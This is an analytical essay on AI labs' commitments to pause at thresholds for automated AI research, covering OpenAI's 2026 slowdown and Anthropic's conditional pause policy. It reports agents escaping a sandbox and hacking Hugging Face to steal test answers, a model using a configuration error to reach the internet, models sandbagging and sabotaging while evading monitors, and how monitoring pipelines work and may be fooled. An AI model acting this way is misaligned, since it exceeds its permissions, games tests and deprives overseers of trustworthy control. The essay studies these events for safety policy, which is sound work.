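Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast progress, but researchers chose which tasks to give the agents and may well choose different ones as the agents improve. In the September analysis, OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes of tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes. That is a sensible way to count successes in engineering, but it gives little information about tasks that are hard to check. Agents also needed plenty of supervision on longer work. Over six months, people intervened at least once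 in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

People also still make most of the decisions. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and to limit the pace of progress, and it says computing power may also limit that pace. It therefore warns that research as a whole will probably not speed up as much as the individual figures suggest. An agent that completes 46% of a class of tasks could be contributing to a fivefold speed-up or to a much smaller one.

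The intern resembles the High threshold more than the Critical one, since it does assigned work, as an engineering assistant would. The system planned for March 2028 is much closer to Critical, so OpenAI has in effect set a target date for a system at or near the level where it has promised to stop. That system need not be superhuman, and OpenAI intends it to work under human supervision, but thousands of copies of a human-level researcher might produce a fivefold speed-up, which would meet the lagging indicator.

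OpenAI does not present its programme to automate research as an unconditional commitment. In September it wrote that, despite the benefits of automated research, it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. In an earlier set of recommendations, it had asked whether the whole field should slow down as it neared systems capable of such self-improvement. In a policy statement after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI promised to advocate international methods for deciding when to slow or stop development.

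OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed its newest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These statements show that OpenAI takes the possibility of slowing seriously, though the thresholds in the framework are much more specific.

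### How far Pachocki accepts the argument

Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* explains why somebody directing this programme might want both the automated researcher and a slowdown. Based on internal results, he strongly expects that AI could keep advancing at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and he fears that nobody is prepared. The first of his three goals for OpenAI, and in his view by far the most urgent, is to build an automated AI researcher, use it to work on alignment in repeated rounds, and keep people involved while AI improves itself. The other two are to spread the benefits of AI and to give everyone a personal AI. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed the same first goal for the company.

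Pachocki accepts much of the argument against stopping. He doubts that people can soon explain unaided how AI generalizes, which is a version of the premise that human researchers are too slow. He wants increasingly automated research to produce new alignment methods while OpenAI builds safety cases for successively more capable systems. He also accepts something like the premise about rivals, since he writes that OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement as "the only way to remain at the frontier".

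But Pachocki does not conclude that OpenAI should keep going. He says that greatly accelerating AI research may not be the right thing for the field to do collectively. He sees two main options: steering research so that alignment and monitoring improve along with AI, and coordinating a slowdown until people have confidence in those measures. He favours a combination. He also writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Someone who fully accepted the argument against pausing would think that a company that stopped alone was giving up its safety plan, whereas Pachocki thinks the plan may require it to stop.

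Pachocki's strongest reason for scaling quickly is defence against other AI, not alignment research. A coordinated slowdown would reduce the need for defence, which depends largely on what AI other developers and attackers have, but it would not reduce the need for an automated alignment researcher. Some defensive work also doesn't require new models. Pachocki describes a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with "the best available models", and a company could do that while its training runs were on hold.

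The essay also contains evidence against relying on stronger AI for alignment. OpenAI has mainly relied on chain-of-thought monitoring to check its models. Training rewards a model for its results without rewarding or penalising its written reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without written reasoning. He hopes to repair the method, partly by combining it with monitors that read a model's internal activity, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

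He also acknowledges weaknesses in alignment training. Rewarding good behaviour directly can fail in situations that the training did not cover. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They still obeyed a rule against manipulating people, but went well beyond what they were supposed to do in other ways. A second approach gives a model good examples to generalize from. If developers then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to redirect its well-meaning reasoning towards whatever achieves them. An automated alignment researcher would need a lot of this goal-directed training.

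Mowshowitz, who had criticised the Superalignment plan in 2023, considers the essay possibly the best account of the situation from inside a major lab. He agrees with Pachocki that the field should speed up alignment and slow down capabilities. But he thinks the hopes in the essay depend on automated alignment researchers, and he still regards relying on them as the worst possible alignment plan, though perhaps the only one the world is willing to try. He would like AI to be better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself, and he blames competition for pushing companies the other way. Pachocki attributes the focus on self-improvement partly to the urgency of alignment research.

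Mowshowitz slightly overstates how much Pachocki depends on the automated researcher. Pachocki also relies on monitoring, voluntary slowdowns and safety standards enforced by outsiders, none of which has to wait for an automated researcher. However, these measures mostly catch failures or gain time. If people cannot find a lasting solution to alignment in that time, Pachocki's plan does depend on whether AI can find one.

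The two also differ over how far to trust OpenAI's statements. Mowshowitz wants the company to turn its promises to slow or stop into hard commitments under laws such as California's SB 53, and he questions Pachocki's claim that Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, argued in response to the essay that nobody can count on every developer to slow down voluntarily. He wants shared safety standards and enough transparency for others to see whether companies meet them. This is close to Pachocki's position, and it implies that OpenAI's framework is not enough by itself.

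### Where the threshold falls

In the test with three capability levels, T is OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which is very high. An AI that matched the best human alignment researchers, but did not surpass them, would fall just short of the leading indicator. That is roughly the "minimum viable product" that Leike and Carlsmith want. An AI that could only run and analyse experiments would be less capable but still useful. A, the level at which AI becomes useful for alignment, is therefore probably below T, and the circularity objection is weak against this threshold. OpenAI could build the researcher it wants, stop before building a superhuman one, and use the halt to work on alignment.

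OpenAI might not be able to use its newest model for alignment research, because its Preparedness Framework calls for additional safeguards before the company uses a Critical model internally or develops it further. OpenAI would then have to rely on the previous model, which could be good enough if it was nearly as capable as the best human researchers.

The lagging indicator complicates this, because OpenAI would confirm a fivefold speed-up only after several months. By then it might already have gone through half a dozen generations of models. The last model from before the speed-up could be far behind the current one, and OpenAI would have to judge whether any of the models in between was safe to use.

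The disadvantage of such a high T is that AI may become dangerous (D) first. A system that can break into well-protected computers without human guidance might escape its overseers long before it is a superhuman scientist. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The incident shows that containment can fail well before AI research is fully automated, though it was not a catastrophe.

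OpenAI has partly allowed for this, because its Critical threshold for cybersecurity also requires it to halt. In practice, T is the first threshold a model crosses, which in 2026 was cybersecurity. Astra crossed it about 18 months before the target date for an automated researcher. If the most important alignment work needs such a researcher, A is above this T and the circularity objection applies after all.

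After a short pause in part of its training, OpenAI set out stronger safeguards for Astra within weeks of its first warning about the model, so it was not permanently stuck, even without an automated alignment researcher to help. But those safeguards involved isolating computers and monitoring for break-ins, which are relatively familiar engineering problems. A standard for AI that drives its own development would depend much more on alignment and monitoring problems that Pachocki considers unsolved.

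The forthcoming rewrite could change T again, even if OpenAI keeps the fivefold figure. Under the present wording, OpenAI must halt until it has specified Critical safeguards. If it specifies them for self-improvement before any model reaches the threshold, it will have met that condition and need not halt. It would still have to show that the safeguards reduce the risk enough for development to continue, and under the current rules its own management would decide whether they do.

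## OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back some of its most advanced training because of safety concerns. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), it had never done so before. OpenAI kept working towards an automated AI researcher during this time, so the episode offers some evidence on whether a company that stops capabilities research must also stop alignment research.

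### The break-in and the first pause

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. The agents broke out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to a METR review described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Pachocki later admitted that OpenAI had tools that could have caught the agents, but had underestimated the system and not used the tools on this test, as Yang Chen reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

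On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for models in training, then brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each affected project to decide whether it could resume. After the incident, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks and included some of Astra's training.

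OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, but it seems to have taken place in late July and early August. OpenAI says that most of the computing power used for Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures. If the pause did happen then, it came before OpenAI had decided that any model might be at the Critical level, and the company stopped because of an accident, without waiting for its Preparedness Framework to require a pause.

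### Had OpenAI already passed its own threshold?

Several outside experts thought that the framework did require a halt, according to Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, published on 25 July. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the unreleased model in the attack looked very much like it met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

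A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached this level. He conceded that the first definition was open to dispute, since the flaws that the agents exploited might not have been severe enough. The second is harder to dispute because the agents' goal was to do well on a test and they came up with the attack themselves, although OpenAI could still question how new the attack was or how well protected Hugging Face had been.

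OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the standard. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with external advisers, overseen by the company's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's later statements imply that it judged that neither model had met the standard. In August it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, at the High level, and in September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. It did not explain in either statement why the other, more capable model in the attack had not met the standard.

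This was the second such dispute of the year. In February, safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. In July, Johnson pointed out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack clearly could work on their own for long periods.

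### Astra and the largest run

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), adding that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the pause as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

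On 18 August, OpenAI added that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Before going ahead, it wanted to use smaller runs to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. As a broader reason, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whose *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) appeared the same day, that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". So although a cybersecurity threshold triggered the restrictions on Astra, OpenAI also doubted whether its models were doing what it intended.

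### What stopped and what continued

Mowshowitz divided the restrictions into three pauses: the completed two-week pause, the continuing limits on Astra, and the hold on the largest run. He considered them more than empty talk, but much less than a halt to all frontier development. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the slowdown would affect later releases.

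A significant number of projects involving Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure computers. The company moved safety and alignment projects first, so some alignment work must have stopped too. Altman also said that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to its new monitoring systems. The Deep View reports that he said OpenAI had shifted a lot of researchers to this work as well.

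In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had also assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. They used Astra to look for weaknesses in those systems and help fix them, so OpenAI was getting safety work from the model whose development it was restricting. In computer security, people can test whether a flaw is real and whether a repair has fixed it, so this work provides little evidence about whether Astra could help as much with alignment.

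OpenAI has published figures on where the computing power freed by the Astra restrictions went, but it has not said how much computing power went to alignment. In the week after 7 August, the share of its chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that OpenAI had moved the computing power to other uses rather than stopped using it.

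Some of the extra training on other models may have been alignment research, but OpenAI's figures do not separate it from the rest. The company mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for chips that they could no longer use on Astra. Its programme to automate research also continued. In August, its researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power by then. A company that wants a pause to favour alignment would have to decide where the freed chips go, because its researchers will otherwise find their own uses for them.

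### The cost of monitoring

Monitoring was the only new safeguard for which OpenAI gave a running cost. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Afterwards, it required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing, and whenever anyone at the company ran Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

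OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitors, where inference means running a model to produce output. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) points out that this is not 20% of all OpenAI's internal inference. It also does not fulfill OpenAI's earlier promise of 20% to its Superalignment team. Monitoring would still require a large amount of compute on an ongoing basis, even when no training was on hold.

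Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked what happens after the monitors catch a model misbehaving in training. He suggested that if OpenAI discards that attempt and continues the run, training might select for models that are better at fooling the monitors. Carroll replied that the company was trying to be careful about this but still had many details to work out. The exchange, which Mowshowitz quotes, took place while the largest run was still on hold.

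### The restart

OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. It said it did so because the new safety and security requirements were in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. OpenAI had said in August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before resuming, but it did not identify any particular result as the basis for the restart.

OpenAI did publish evidence about Astra, which it released on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. In one experiment, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, along with decoy targets that they could attack instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also didn't try to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission to act. In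 a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol.

These are large improvements, but the first test closely resembles the failure OpenAI had just suffered. Calvin had warned in August against judging all safety work by whether it would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. A model could learn to leave such decoys alone and still misbehave in a situation nobody had thought to test.

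Astra also continues the decline in monitoring that Pachocki described, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. But good behaviour in a test proves less when a model is better at hiding, so part of the evidence for releasing Astra was weaker than the same results would have been for Sol.

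In August, OpenAI described controls meant to keep its riskier work off the internet. In September, one of its research models nevertheless used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it began about three weeks after the largest run had restarted. OpenAI's willingness to stop again is encouraging, but the incident casts doubt on its earlier judgement that it was ready to resume.

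### Alignment research during a halt

The slowdown shows that a company can build stronger models more slowly and still do alignment research. OpenAI delayed its largest run, kept its staff and existing models, and gave alignment projects priority for secure computers.

However, OpenAI faced an easier problem than a company halting over AI research automation might. It was responding to a model's skill at breaking into computers, and it could restrict that model while its researchers kept using other agents to write code and run experiments. A halt over AI research automation might have to restrict those agents, which alignment researchers also rely on. Moving alignment projects to safer computers would not help much if the company had promised to stop using the AI that did the projects.

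The pauses were also too short to test whether a company that pauses alone falls behind. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI paused anyway and still released Astra in early September, about when Mowshowitz says the market expected it. A few weeks' delay to a later model is a real setback, but nobody outside the company can tell how large it was, and its rivals had little time to take advantage.

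OpenAI also decided for itself when Astra had become too dangerous, which work to stop and when to resume it. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack independently, but OpenAI did not name any outside body that had approved the restart. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort. He told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally.

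In August, commercial pressure partly favoured stopping. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the pause rational self-interest, since nobody wants to train models that keep hacking their way out and creating legal and security liabilities. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI more credit but agreed that it had little choice. An AI that greatly sped up research without breaking into anything would create no such liabilities and would be the most valuable tool OpenAI had ever built, so keeping a promise to halt would go against its commercial interests.

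## Anthropic's change from a promise to pause to a conditional one

OpenAI still promises in its rulebook to halt at a threshold. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 but withdrew it in February 2026, arguing that a developer that pauses while its rivals continue may leave the world less safe. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached its threshold for AI research automation, but the rewritten policy did not oblige it to stop.

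### The original promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other companies were doing.

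Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined. It says that its models were then little more than chat interfaces, and that it hoped to define the higher levels once it knew more about what such AI would be like. It also hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help. The promise was therefore most precise at the levels where it was easiest to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons, at what it calls a reasonable cost. It credits the policy with making it develop better filters, which is some evidence that a promise like this can change what a company does.

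Version 2.0, from October 2024, added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, because Anthropic feared progress might become too fast for it to evaluate the risks. Version 2.1 split this threshold into the two levels described earlier, the automation of entry-level research and a dramatic acceleration of progress. At the lower level, Anthropic would have to write a case identifying the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

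People could write such a case with existing methods. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any frontier model clearly beyond Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 that day. In the test with three capability levels, T was low and Anthropic could pass it without an automated alignment researcher, so the circularity objection hardly applied. The higher level would have tested the promise much harder, but Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later.

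### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's main reason for the change in version 3.0 is that careful developers who pause lose their ability to do safety research, which is the premise about rivals in the argument against stopping. Anthropic added that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

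In its announcement, Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the ambiguous results made the case for action weak. Governments had meanwhile shifted their priorities towards competitiveness and growth.

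Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The report's strictest standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considered meeting it "currently not possible" and thought doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

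This problem resembles the circularity objection, although it has nothing to do with automated research. A company that promised to halt until it had such security would need help that it could not compel, so the halt might never end. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It could also have kept the promise and accepted a halt of unknown length, but the premise about rivals is an argument against that.

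Anthropic's reasoning is broader than the argument for automated alignment research. People running every alignment experiment by hand would still want recent models to study, so Anthropic's case for continuing would hold even if automated alignment researchers were proven not to work. But it is less specific about what would be lost in a pause. Anthropic's argument largely depends on rivals continuing, while someone who thinks only an automated researcher can solve alignment has a reason to build one even without rivals.

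Anthropic expects AI to do much of its alignment research, but in its recommendations for the whole industry it treats the automation of safety work as a source of danger. It warns that once AI research is automated, AI may be doing much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments and may be good at deception. It says developers should then hold safety evidence to a very high standard and consider whether AI has manipulated it.

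### The present threshold

The latest version that Anthropic has published appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if either of these is true:

- Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of the automation of AI research.

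For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. It compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

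Anthropic gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in an ordinary year a developer triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms. The gains multiply, so the effective scale of its AI grows 9-fold in one such year and 81-fold in two. A developer that achieves 81-fold growth in one year has therefore doubled its rate of progress.

This requires much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to reach the 81, which means making three ordinary years of improvement in one. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model in which labour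 and experimental computing power matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to speed up by a factor of four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's final guess is that labour would have to speed up by a factor of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models speed them up about 12 times.

Alignment researchers write code and run experiments too, so AI that speeds up its users this much should already be very useful to them. A is therefore probably well below this threshold for empirical alignment research. The estimate provides little information about hard-to-check tasks, and a tenfold speed-up in capabilities research leaves alignment researchers much less time for those tasks.

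In July, Anthropic narrowed the threshold to exclude a case it had discussed, in which progress was steady or slowing but would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that this trend might continue. The exclusion makes sense if the worry is runaway acceleration. But if AI did most of the research while other sources of progress ran out, people would have just as much trouble understanding and checking its work. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define.

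### Had Anthropic reached it?

Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, argued that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and objected that Anthropic had used a weak staff survey as evidence and had neglected the acceleration that could come before full automation. An updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, also concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. METR criticised the evidence but did not find that the risk was high.

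In June the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, published Favaro and Clark's report, *When AI builds itself*. According to figures that Anthropic released that month, relayed by Tom's Hardware, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic also reported that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company warned that misalignment could become more frequent and less understood until people lost control of the systems.

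These figures help explain why the Institute wanted the world to keep the option of slowing or pausing, preferably with other developers taking part. They don't establish whether the threshold had been met, because eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. They also show that pausing would be harder if Anthropic waited until AI was writing nearly everything.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic found that the pace of progress had not yet doubled, but SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident of this than before. This was partly because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model, so outsiders may learn little from release dates about how far automation has gone.

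METR published two further assessments on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. With a factor that close to 2, whether the threshold was crossed depends on small choices about how to measure progress.

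The second assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used extensive internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. When they included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

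Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, which bears on the last part of the definition. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. Competition was also its reason for giving up the promise to pause.

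On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Including expected acceleration is sensible, given that Anthropic had warned in an earlier draft of the prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. It later added that this had already happened.

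Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's newsroom or policy pages. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

### What the threshold now requires

Under version 2, Anthropic could not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. At the present threshold, it instead plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development, use AI to search those records for threats, and assess Claude's alignment systematically. It also aims to find ways around its safeguards more effectively than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It must obtain an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a model beyond the threshold.

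Anthropic still thinks that every developer at this level should make a strong argument that its AI will not cause a catastrophe, whether through users, employees or the AI's own actions. This is much like a safety case, but it is now a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It commits itself to delay only in certain circumstances, which it describes in Appendix A:

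- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model beyond the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk.

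If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay.

The first commitment answers the argument from competitors well, because a company with a clear lead can pause for a while and still have the best models, so it can still do safety research. But the commitment ends if the company loses its lead. The second would make Anthropic follow an industry that had already become careful. Neither applies when developers are close together and at least one of them cannot show that it is safe. This is probably the usual situation, since Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also the situation in which a promise to pause would matter most.

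Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any case Appendix A does not cover. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases to make its models safer, but this does not commit it to doing so.

### Can safety research outweigh a pause?

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The rules become stricter if the company concludes that AI like its own imposes a high risk across the industry, but wants to continue partly because it adds little to the danger that others already create. It must then compare itself with its competitors, describe its efforts to get the risks regulated, and set out any benefits of continuing, including its ability to contribute to safety research.

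A safety plan can therefore outweigh the reasons to pause. The policy doesn't limit how much weight the company may give to its own research, or set a level of risk at which that benefit stops counting. The incentive problem can also enter the official analysis, because safety research tends to become more valuable as the danger grows. Evidence that ought to stop the company then also makes its own research look more valuable.

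The entry need not favour continuing, however. Anthropic has to consider the benefits of keeping its existing models as well as those of building more capable ones. Most of the benefit to safety research could come from existing models, which would make it a poor reason to train the next one. An honest analysis would weigh how much alignment research a new model would make possible against how much closer it would bring the company to losing control. Separate estimates for empirical and conceptual work would help, since a new model may add a lot to the first and little to the second.

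If the comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to continue, the Risk Report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic created to oversee its mission. This is a real check because the people making the argument cannot approve it alone. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The outcome may therefore depend on people who have bet their careers on the view that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the world safer.

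### Was the change justified?

The best defence of version 3 is that Anthropic was unlikely to keep the old promise as competition grew, and that a company does more good with a plan it will follow. Anthropic now sets itself public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them just because it cannot meet them. By April it had reached two of the first goals, one of which was to launch its ambitious security research projects. METR has also been able to criticise the Risk Reports in detail, whereas readers of the old policy could know that Anthropic had promised to stop and still know little about how it judged the danger.

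But goals that a company can realistically reach may fall far short of what would make AI safe. Launching a security project can meet a roadmap goal, but the weights remain vulnerable until the project succeeds. A company could meet every goal on schedule and still lack the strong safety argument that it thinks everyone at this level should have. The old promise at least let Anthropic continue only if it had adequate safeguards, and Anthropic has not replaced that with a condition that applies regardless of what its rivals do.

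Commenting on the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that looked harmless, he expects its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. If a model were obviously risky but technically below the threshold, he expects the developer would act as though it had crossed it. He would still like companies to honour a threshold when they think a case should not count, because he sees that as the purpose of a commitment. His prediction is fairly generous to the companies, since he expects them to respond to obvious danger. But the danger from automated research may not be obvious, because a scheming AI, or one that makes subtle mistakes in alignment research, could look harmless for a long time.

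He also notes a commercial reason to doubt that Anthropic will hold back. By his reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that tells investors this would find it expensive to stop at a threshold for automated research. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

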